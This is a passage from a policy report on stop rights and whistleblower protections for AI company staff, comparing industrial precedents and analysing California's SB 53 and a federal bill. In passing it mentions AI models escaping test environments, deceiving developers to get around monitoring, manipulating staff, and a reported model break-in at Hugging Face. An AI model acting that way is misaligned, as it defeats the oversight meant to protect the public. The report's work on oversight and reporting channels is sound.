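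A right to stop work is harder to apply to releases. A team can often work out within half an hour whether a model has escaped its test environment, but experts could argue for months about whether its safeguards are adequate. A right to stop releases would therefore need a deadline and someone with the authority to settle the disagreement. It would also need a limit on repeated use, or an engineer could turn it into a veto by raising the same objection again.

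### Stopping the release in versions A and B

In version A, the engineer can't stop the release but could persuade others to delay it by telling them that the team cut the test short. OpenAI's Capabilities Report is supposed to include any observations that should affect how the SAG interprets the results, and a shortened test plainly belongs there. If the engineer helps write the report, the simplest step is to mention the shortened test in it. The SAG could then ask for the missing testing, and leadership would have to choose between waiting and releasing the model with the gap documented.

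If someone else writes the report, the engineer can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation to check whether the SAG appears to know about the problem, though the summary may be too short to show this. The framework gives the engineer no right to present evidence directly to the SAG, so the warning may have to go through a manager or Compliance. The paging rule doesn't help here, because monitoring a model's behaviour won't detect that staff have misdescribed a test.

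At Anthropic, the engineer can raise the shortened test in feedback on the draft Risk Report, which also goes to the board and the Trust. The Trust can then request an external review, although the model may already be public by then.

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum could presumably delay a launch if it learned about the shortened test. Google hasn't publicly explained how a junior engineer would report this to the forum.

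In version B, where nobody has broken a rule, an engineer at OpenAI can try to persuade the CEO or the board, but they may already have seen the same evidence. If the engineer is worried about a model still in training and is on call when the monitor flags it, they could help pause the flagged activity. Without an alert, the engineer's own judgement, however well founded, doesn't trigger the pause rule.

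At Anthropic, an engineer's chances of stopping a release or training run depend on why the company wants to go ahead. If the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer believe the safeguards are adequate, the Responsible Scaling Policy allows them to proceed. If they rely heavily on marginal risk analysis, the engineer's written objection would reach the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust while either could still refuse approval.

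## How stop rights for junior workers function in other industries

Some older industries let their lowest-ranking workers interrupt production, refuse a dangerous task or formally contest a decision. Four American and Japanese arrangements differ mainly in how quickly someone must respond and who has the last word:

| | Toyota's cord | Stop-work authority on US offshore rigs | US right to refuse dangerous work | Differing professional opinion at the US nuclear regulator |
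|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any line worker | Anyone on the facility, including contractors | An employee exposed to the danger | Any employee or contractor |
| What triggers it? | A defect, a parts problem or a need for help | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | Imminent risk of death or serious injury, with no time for an inspection | Disagreement with an established position |
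| How fast must others respond? | Within about 5 to 30 seconds, or the line stops | Immediately | No set time | Within 135 business days, a goal set in 2023 |
| Who may continue or restart the work? | The team leader | A person the company designates | The employer, without the person who refused | Managers, who keep the decision throughout |
| Known use | About 5,000 pulls a day at one plant | None on the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the disaster | No official figures in the regulator's guidance | Roughly 10 a year at most |

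### Toyota's cord

A Toyota worker who notices a problem pulls a cord beside the assembly line. A lamp on a signboard shows which station needs help, and a supervisor hurries over. Toyota UK Magazine describes this as permission for every worker to stop production, but the line usually keeps moving. A 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), explains that the line continues to a fixed position, where each worker has completed one job. This gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the stations in step if the line does stop.

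After a worker pulls the cord, the supervisor has about 5 to 30 seconds to fix the problem, according to a manual by Liker and Meier that Lean Blog (2026) summarises. If the supervisor fixes it in time, they pull the cord again and the line never stops. The worker is asking for help, and the line stops automatically if the help comes too late, so the worker doesn't have to persuade anyone that the problem is serious.

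Toyota pays for these quick responses by employing many team leaders. One of its Japanese plants had one for every eight workers, according to a visitor's report in Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012). Workers there pulled the cords almost constantly, but the visitor saw the line stop only once. At Toyota's Kentucky plant, workers pulled the cord about 5,000 times a day while building 2,000 vehicles, according to a company virtual tour cited in Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing*.

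Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan had a similar cord but pulled it only twice a week. A report quoted by Lean Blog (2007) attributed this to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before opening the plant and had trained team leaders to answer the calls, so the problem was probably not equipment or staffing. Any differences between the two plants in size, defects or what workers counted as a reason to pull the cord could hardly explain such a large gap.

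### Stop-work authority and the Deepwater Horizon

Federal rules for offshore oil and gas, published in the eCFR, require companies to let all personnel stop work that creates an imminent danger. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work may resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

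The rule dates from 2013, but the companies involved in the Deepwater Horizon disaster already had similar policies when BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the rig on 20 April 2010. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean, the rig's owner, required every employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident. Bromwich (2011), in *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, told Congress that federal investigators had found several reasons the crew could have stopped work that day, but nobody did.

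About two hours before the explosions, the crew tested whether the cement in the well would hold and saw a pressure difference that should have alarmed them. After some discussion and a second test, they put it down to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded, and carried on. BP hadn't told Transocean about earlier decisions that had made the operation riskier. The project was also more than $58 million over budget.

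According to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon*, investigators counted the rig crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause of the accident, although they found no evidence that the crew knew about the multiple anomalies of 19 and 20 April. The crew might have acted differently with fuller information, but the right to stop work did not help them while they believed the well was safe.

Workers who recognise a danger may be too frightened to stop work. In November 2012, an explosion killed workers on a Black Elk Energy production platform. All 24 people on board worked for contractors, and government investigators found that they hadn't stopped work because they feared losing their jobs. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, cited this case in its 2016 report on Macondo. The CSB argued that the federal stop-work rule promised workers freedom from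 reprisal but didn't do enough to protect them.

The CSB also objected to making workers responsible for stopping dangerous work. A worker might be criticized for a costly stop, or blamed after an accident for not stopping work. The United Kingdom imposes no such duty on the safety representatives that offshore workers elect. In Norway, a representative who halts work isn't liable for the company's losses. Contractors can vote for these representatives too.

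Other countries also give the regulator a say in when work restarts. In Norway, a safety representative can halt immediately dangerous work until the labour inspectorate decides whether it may continue. In Australia, if a representative and a supervisor disagree, either can ask the regulator to inspect, and work may resume only after the regulator finds the activity safe. In the UK, two representatives who see an imminent risk can trigger a report to the regulator, which may prohibit the activity. On American rigs, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company decides when to resume. The CSB expected regulators to intervene only rarely, but thought the possibility of intervention gave both sides a strong reason to settle their dispute.

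### Refusing dangerous work

In 1974, maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio had to clear objects from a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. On 28 June, one of them fell through it and died. Two others, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to managers, and Deemer contacted the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. When their foreman ordered them to work on the old screen on 10 July, they refused. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the last six hours of their shift and put written reprimands in their files.

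In 1980 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a regulation protecting workers who refuse dangerous work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981). OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* lists strict conditions. Employees must genuinely believe they face an imminent danger, and a reasonable person must agree that it could kill or seriously injure them. They must first ask the employer to fix the hazard where possible, and there must be too little time for an inspection. OSHA also says they must have had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment. Anyone punished for refusing has only 30 days to complain.

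Even when their refusal is justified, employees cannot order their employer to correct the hazard or clear other people from the area, according to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The employer doesn't have to pay them for the time they refuse to work. They can also lose their jobs if a court later decides they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

Most AI engineers who oppose a release would not meet these conditions, because any harm would fall on other people and might be months away. Some transport laws are broader and let truck drivers and seamen refuse work they reasonably believe could seriously injure the public, if they have first asked their employer to correct the problem. Lawmakers could write similar laws for AI.

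### Contesting a decision at the nuclear regulator

A directive from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2023), which regulates US nuclear power plants, lets any of its employees or contractors file a "differing professional opinion" against an established technical, legal or policy position. A panel of employees who know the subject reviews the opinion. A senior manager then makes a decision and explains it in writing, and the person who filed can appeal.

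At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a panel of at least three members reviews a staff objection, and the person who filed it can nominate one of them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*. In a 2017 case, NRC staff contested the agency's approval of a plant owner's requests. The panel reported on 5 June, and the responsible director decided on 28 June. In July, the NRC published the objections, the panel's report and the decision, so outsiders could compare the arguments.

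Filing an opinion doesn't give staff a veto, although managers should act sooner if it appears to raise an immediate safety problem. The NRC's 2023 directive set goals of 135 business days (more than six months) for a decision and 77 business days for an appeal. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that the NRC revised its procedures in March 2026 to shorten the process significantly.

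People seldom use the procedure. In charts in the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, the scale stops at 10 a year for differing professional opinions and at 25 for "non-concurrences", a separate route for staff who object to a draft before the agency settles its position. The NRC expects informal discussion to resolve most disagreements, which may partly explain the low numbers. Fear of retaliation may be another reason. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that this fear has often deterred people from using government dissent channels, even where agencies formally prohibit retaliation.

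### Why workers use a stop right, or don't

Toyota expects workers to pull the cord when in doubt and team leaders to respond promptly and helpfully, according to the Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety*. Workers therefore practise using the right on small problems and learn how their bosses will react. An offshore worker, by contrast, may first consider using it in an emergency, when a wrong call could hold up the whole operation.

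Contract staff need the same protection as employees, as the Black Elk case shows. Workers also need to know enough to recognise a problem. An evaluator might dismiss an odd result, as the Deepwater Horizon crew dismissed the pressure reading, if they see only one test and don't know that another team found something similar.

This evidence comes from plant visits, company figures and accident investigations, not controlled studies. It can't show how much each condition matters or how often workers prevented an accident by stopping an operation. But an unused stop right is poor evidence that the work is safe. An AI company that adopted a stop right would learn more by recording how often staff used it, how quickly someone responded and what happened to those staff afterwards.

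### A proposal for emergency pauses in AI

Hastings-Woodhouse applies several of these ideas to a hypothetical US government project to build AGI. Under her proposal, even a low-level technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could immediately halt a training run by telling a designated contact, who would carry out the pause. More senior staff would take turns as the contact and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

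A longer pause would need more senior approval. For example, the employee might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. If they found the threat credible, the matter could go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Unless someone resolved the concern earlier, the board would decide whether to resume. Before resuming, the technical team would have to present evidence that continuing would not pose an intolerable risk.

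Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an employee could use this power for sabotage. Under a weaker version, staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to review the request quickly. She worries that this might be too slow if an AI system could improve itself dramatically within hours or minutes, a possibility she calls speculative but hard to rule out. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

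She also proposes a separate dissent channel, modelled on the NRC's, for slower-moving concerns. Staff and contractors could stay anonymous by using a representative, and could appeal the result.

Her paper describes Toyota's cord as triggering an automatic stop, but a supervisor usually has a few seconds to respond before production halts. Her proposal would halt training first and review the concern afterwards. Stopping first makes sense if the danger might grow during the review, but it also makes each false alarm more disruptive. OpenAI's paging rule is closer to Toyota's system because it gives staff time to rule out a problem before work stops, although an employee can't trigger it.

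### How far the comparison holds

Stopping an assembly line may halt production for minutes, and a supervisor can usually see the fault. Pausing a large training run leaves very expensive computers idle, and experts may disagree about whether there is any danger. Offshore drilling is a closer comparison because the Deepwater Horizon crew also had an ambiguous test result and a project that was behind schedule. Their case shows how easily people under pressure can find an innocent explanation, which is a good reason to have someone else check, though it doesn't mean that every odd result should stop work for weeks.

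Reviewing each stop quickly would make it far less disruptive than a veto. If staff paused a training run for one hour every week, and every alarm was false, the run would lose about 0.6% of its time, plus restart time. OpenAI already accepts a much larger burden to monitor its models.

A long pause could put an AI company behind its competitors, but an hour's delay would make little difference. Such a short stop is most useful, though, for concerns that someone can check quickly.

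In version A, where the team cut a safety test short, the engineer has a good case for a short stop. The CSB argued that losing a critical safety barrier should justify stopping work even without an imminent danger, and a missing test could justify a stop in the same way. Someone could check the logs and order the remaining tests before people agree on how dangerous the model is.

In version B, everyone has followed the rules and the dispute is about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A procedure like the NRC's would suit this engineer better because it would provide a knowledgeable panel, a written answer and an appeal, but it would have to be much faster. OpenAI declared its safeguards for the Astra model good enough for release less than four weeks after announcing that the model might have reached the Critical threshold. An answer after 135 business days would have come months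 too late to affect that decision.

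## California's SB 53 and the employees it covers

California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. Since January 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has also protected some employees of AI companies who report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025. Employees can sue to enforce either protection, but they may not be able to sue over promises in a company's own reporting policy.

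### Two levels of protection

California's older, general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects employees who report a breach of the law if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. According to the text on FindLaw, this applies whether or not reporting breaches is part of the employee's job. An employer also may not punish someone it suspects has reported a breach or is about to.

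SB 53 made this protection much more useful by giving AI companies new legal duties, and any employee can report a breach of them. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

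But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A rule that an engineer relied on could therefore be gone within months. Promises outside the framework, such as those in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, may not count.

The newer protection, section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, is for "covered employees". They may also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed every rule. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

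- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The two sections differ in other ways that could matter to someone deciding whether to report. Covered employees can use both.

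| | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employee (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| What may they report? | A breach of any law or regulation, including SB 53 | A breach of SB 53's rules for developers, or a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
| Whom may they tell? | Any government or law enforcement agency, a boss, or a colleague with power to investigate | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a boss, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
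| May they refuse work? | Yes, if it would break the law | The section adds no such right |
| What about trade secrets? | The employer may still act against someone who breaches their confidentiality | The section contains no such exception |
| Does it protect relatives? | Yes, an employer may not punish an employee for a relative's report | The section doesn't mention them |

Neither section protects someone who goes to a journalist. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority".

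Critics say SB 53 defines catastrophic risk too narrowly. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, whereas New York protects people who report a significant danger to even one person. A model that killed hundreds of people separately over several months might not qualify, because the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises the exclusion of lawful federal government activity, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people.

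### Who counts as a covered employee?

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and a court's decision about who is covered could depend on almost any word of that definition.

The word "employee" excludes independent contractors. But the employment lawyer Smith (2026) notes that employers sometimes misclassify their employees as contractors. A misclassified worker might still qualify, and LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could try to argue that they are one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, also points to California's broad rules on when two companies jointly employ someone, and suggests that AI developers make sure their contractors' practices comply. The employment must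 also come under California law, so an engineer in London would not normally be covered.

"Responsible for" is probably the hardest phrase to interpret. It could refer to an employee's formal job description or the work they actually do, and to their main duty or any duty, however small. Section 1102.5 protects employees regardless of their duties, but protection under SB 53 depends on them. SB 53 might not protect an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own area.

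"Assessing, managing, or addressing" is broader, since any one of the three is enough. Testing for dangerous abilities assesses risk, maintaining a safeguard manages it, and fixing a security hole addresses it.

The words "risk of" also help employees, because an employee can be responsible for the risk of an incident that has never happened. Luskin objects that people shouldn't have to wait for something as dramatic as a critical safety incident before they can blow the whistle, but the definition doesn't require them to wait.

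There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

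SB 53 has two different definitions of these incidents. The definition in the Business and Professions Code determines what companies must report to the state, and it counts the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The definition in the Labor Code determines who is a covered employee, and it also counts theft that leads to property loss. The broad reading of "covered employee" is based on this small difference.

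LawAI explains that everyone who works on information security helps address the risk that an intruder will access sensitive data. If property loss is enough, SB 53's definition of a covered employee could include all of them, and perhaps a large share of the company. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but says a court may have to decide.

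The text offers support for both sides. SB 53 tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broad reading. But it also refers to "employees who are not covered employees", so the definition must leave some people out. Here is how five jobs might fare if the person wants to report a danger that breaks no law:

| Job | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
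| Evaluations engineer | Covered | Covered if the tests concern catastrophic risks, but perhaps not if they measure general quality |
| Security engineer | Covered, because protecting the weights reduces the risk of theft | Probably not covered, unless the company has given them a role in catastrophic-risk work |
| Pretraining researcher | Uncertain; covered if their duties include watching for dangerous behaviour or abilities | Not covered |
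| Product manager | Uncertain; covered if they are responsible for a model's safeguards at launch | Not covered |
| Contract red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses | Not covered, unless a court decides they are really an employee | Not covered, with the same exception |

Section 1102.5 protects the first four if they report a breach of the law. The red-teamer generally can't claim that protection either, even though the job is to look for dangers. Like any member of the public, the red-teamer can report a critical safety incident to OES under SB 53, but without protection from retaliation.

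A pretraining researcher, who trains models every day, may be the first to notice that one is behaving strangely, but may have no protection for reporting it as a danger. The researcher could tell a colleague on the safety team, who could then make a protected report. However, that conversation might not be protected, and the colleague would need good reason to believe what the researcher said.

In practice the company makes the first decision about who is covered. It must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a permanent notice in the workplace and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by sending each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and having them acknowledge receipt. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to identify their covered employees and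 send them the notice. A personal notice is worth keeping, because the company would find it hard to argue that an employee who received one wasn't covered. An employee who received no personal notice may still be covered, since the company may have interpreted the definition too narrowly or just put up a poster.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation and any actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

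For covered employees, SB 53 fills two gaps in OpenAI's published policy, which sets no deadline for updates on a safety concern and lets Compliance decide whether to tell the board's committee about it. But the law doesn't require a company to finish an investigation by a set date or to delay a release while it investigates.

The exception for accused officers may also be hard to apply. If an engineer reports that the CEO has accepted a reckless level of risk, the CEO might call this a difference of opinion rather than an allegation of wrongdoing, and so claim the right to read the report.

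SB 53 doesn't define a "reasonable" reporting process. LawAI worries that a company could assign the process to in-house lawyers or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also warns that anonymous reporters are easier to identify if only a small group may use the channel, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them. Opening the channel to all staff would make reporters harder to identify, but SB 53 guarantees access only to covered employees.

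Employees can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline without first using the internal channel. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. LawAI's claim that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements is therefore too strong, though the law doesn't guarantee confidentiality as clearly at later stages.

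### An honest report may not be a protected one

A covered employee may use the internal channel with a good-faith belief, but section 1107.1 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. Good faith depends on the employee's sincerity, while reasonable cause also depends on the evidence.

Suppose an evaluations engineer sees a model answer one alarming question about a pathogen and honestly concludes that it could help someone start a pandemic. The engineer reports this anonymously without checking whether the answer was correct or whether a textbook has the same information. The engineer has used the channel properly, but if the company identifies and dismisses them, a court might find that one unchecked answer didn't give them reasonable cause. LawAI points out that the engineer would then have no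 claim under section 1107.1.

The standard is fairly friendly to employees, who can be wrong about the danger and keep their protection. They need only reasonable cause to believe the risk exists, though Luskin argues that they would have to show it was foreseeable and material. They must still connect what they saw to a particular kind of incident and to harm on a huge scale. LawAI fears that this will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can estimate a new model's likely death toll with much confidence.

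A cautious engineer would explain in the report what they observed, how it could lead to one of the listed kinds of incident, and why the harm could be so large.

### What an employee can win in court

If a company dismisses a covered employee after a report, the employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is well above "more likely than not". OpenAI's policy doesn't specify who has the burden of proof.

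Employees who sue under section 1102.5 get a similar advantage. In 2022, the California Supreme Court clarified in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* that courts must apply the Labor Code's own burden-of-proof rule to these claims, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Smith explains that since 2024 the law has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone soon after a protected report, although the employer can rebut that presumption.

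Before trial, a court may also issue a temporary order under section 1107.1 if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the section. The court must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak without the order. It might order the company to keep someone in their job while the case continues. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company may still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct. For AI researchers, speed could matter more than money, because a dismissed researcher loses access to the model in dispute.

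It is less clear what the employee would win. SB 53 mentions legal fees and court orders but doesn't list back pay, compensation or punitive damages. Luskin expects more litigation over this. Greenberg Traurig reads the law as allowing employees to claim damages for any harm they suffer. Someone who reported a breach of law has a stronger claim to damages, because section 1102.5 already makes employers liable for them. A workplace notice about that section, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, also lists reinstatement and lost wages.

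An employer that violates section 1102.5 can owe the employee a further penalty of up to $10,000. LawAI calls this meagre. It is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The penalty is for violations of "this section", so an employee who suffers retaliation only for reporting a danger that breaks no law, under section 1107.1, may not receive it. The damages and bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably deter a company more than the penalty.

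Some employees may never reach a courtroom. Luskin notes that SB 53 still permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

Employees can sue over retaliation, but they can't sue to make a company follow its safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue over breaches of the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million each, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

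### Which companies have to comply

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (100 trillion trillion). The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Section 1107.1 protects covered employees at frontier developers of any size. Only large developers must provide the anonymous channel and follow a published framework, and only they face the $1 million penalties.

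On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. Google and Meta easily exceed the revenue threshold, so LawAI presumably left them out because there was no public evidence that they had trained a big enough model.

Anthropic wasn't on the list either. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published an essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, explains that this count includes training after the initial run. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

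The disclosure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is exempt. The company would be a frontier developer if it had trained, or even started training, a single model above the threshold. Anthropic has also acted as though the law applies. In a letter supporting the bill, which the Assembly committee quotes, it said SB 53 would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". It later published a framework to comply with the law.

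Even if Anthropic acts as though SB 53 applies to it, that doesn't prove the law does apply. If Anthropic disputed this in a lawsuit, a dismissed employee would have to show that the company had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies usually keep these figures secret, so the employee would probably need Anthropic's own records.

The threshold can also matter at a company that is clearly a frontier developer. Most of SB 53's duties concern frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that lies about testing a smaller model may not have broken SB 53, unless its published framework covers that model. But the Labor Code section refers to foundation models, which can be any size. A covered employee could therefore report a catastrophic danger from the smaller model, while a colleague who isn't covered might have no breach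 of law to report.

Anthropic now thinks the threshold is too high. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, so a rule based only on 10^26 operations could miss capable models. He said Anthropic had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 since June, which would probably affect it more than most developers because it trains its models more efficiently. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

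McCandlish also said that the threshold had left the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face unregulated. A lower threshold might not have changed that, because under SB 53 losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. However, the rule on deceptive models might have applied.

### Why not protect everyone?

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the March 2025 version of the bill would have protected any employee of a covered developer who reported a "critical risk", defined as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law has a lower casualty threshold but protects fewer people. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections in September 2025, one of several changes that the Assembly committee says were meant to address opponents' concerns.

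Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued in a joint letter that the whistleblower sections were unnecessary because existing law protected people who reported illegal acts involving AI. They said that illegality was a clear standard, but that people in research may disagree significantly about what is risky, so a "specific and substantial danger" could mean different things to different people. They also objected to special rules for one industry.

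This argument has some merit. A company can't look up whether a model poses a substantial danger the way it can look up whether it has broken a rule. Putting the burden of proof on the company may also tempt poor performers to file reports to protect their jobs. Limiting the right to people who work on these risks should produce better-informed reports, as LawAI acknowledges.

But the law already guards against poor reports by protecting only employees who have reasonable cause. A product manager who has seen the results of a failed safeguard test might meet that standard, though one who has merely read something frightening online would not. It is hard to see why the job title of someone who meets it should matter. SB 53 also protects only reports made to bosses, investigators and officials, so a mistaken report needn't embarrass the company in public.

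The case for leaving out contractors is even weaker. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that outside evaluators are well placed to oversee models because they don't have the same conflicts of interest as the developer. But a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from warning a regulator, and SB 53 doesn't override it. A company could hire outsiders to look for dangers and then ignore what they found.

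Ganz and Koch also think the law puts too much of the burden on individuals. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessment, but by their reading it doesn't have to disclose the details of a particular danger or act on it before harm occurs. Employees then have to give the warning themselves, and they may lose their careers for doing so.

### The law's first year

In February 2026 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Outsiders still find the law hard to judge because whistleblower reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these reports each year, starting in 2027. This information will include only reports from covered employees,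 so it won't show how often other staff reported breaches.

The Attorney General's office will need people who can understand these reports. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported in November that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". But LawAI finds that he has no clear mandate to intervene if a company hasn't broken the law. He can pass a report to the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but SB 53 gives none of them the power to stop a release.

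In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws on AI safety. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Auditors might find some of the same problems as employees, but an audit framework doesn't give contract red-teamers the right to report safety concerns to the state.

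From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." Its task doesn't include the definition of "covered employee," and the Legislature would have to make any change. Federal law could also override SB 53, and President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI rules.

### The cut-short test and the risky release under SB 53

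In version A, where the company falsely stated that it completed a safety test, the engineer has good protection even if they aren't a covered employee. The statement may be illegal, and cutting the test short may have broken the company's published framework. The engineer can tell a manager, the Attorney General or OES. The logs should give the engineer reasonable cause, even if the company later shows that the missing hours were immaterial or that whoever wrote the statement honestly thought the test was complete.

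The engineer can also refuse to repeat the false statement in another document, but this is riskier than reporting it. Section 1102.5 protects refusal to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation". Unlike the reporting rule, the refusal rule doesn't mention reasonable cause, so an engineer who was wrong about the law might lose protection. The engineer should also check whether the company used at least 10^26 computing operations to train the model, because if it didn't, the false statement might not break SB 53.

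In version B, where the company has followed every rule but the engineer thinks the release is reckless, the engineer's legal protection depends on their job and the kind of danger. An engineer who tests whether models can help make biological weapons is covered on either reading. If the model gives expert-level help and its safeguards fail against simple tricks, the engineer can report this to the Attorney General and sue if the company retaliates.

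The same engineer might have no protection for warning that criminals could use a model to attack hospitals. If people direct the attacks, the danger doesn't count as a catastrophic risk unless it also fits another part of the definition. A pretraining researcher with the same evidence about biological weapons might not be covered at all. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 gives either of them a right to refuse to work on the release, because the work is legal.

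## The federal bill, other US states and the European Union

A pending bill in the US Congress would protect workers at any level who report a serious danger from AI, even if no one has broken the law. The European Union already protects a wider group of people, and since August 2026 that protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It doesn't mention their duties or seniority, and it sets no minimum size for the company or the model. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers that break no law only if they are responsible for certain risks. Under the federal bill, a pretraining researcher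 or a contract red-teamer would have the same rights as the head of safety.

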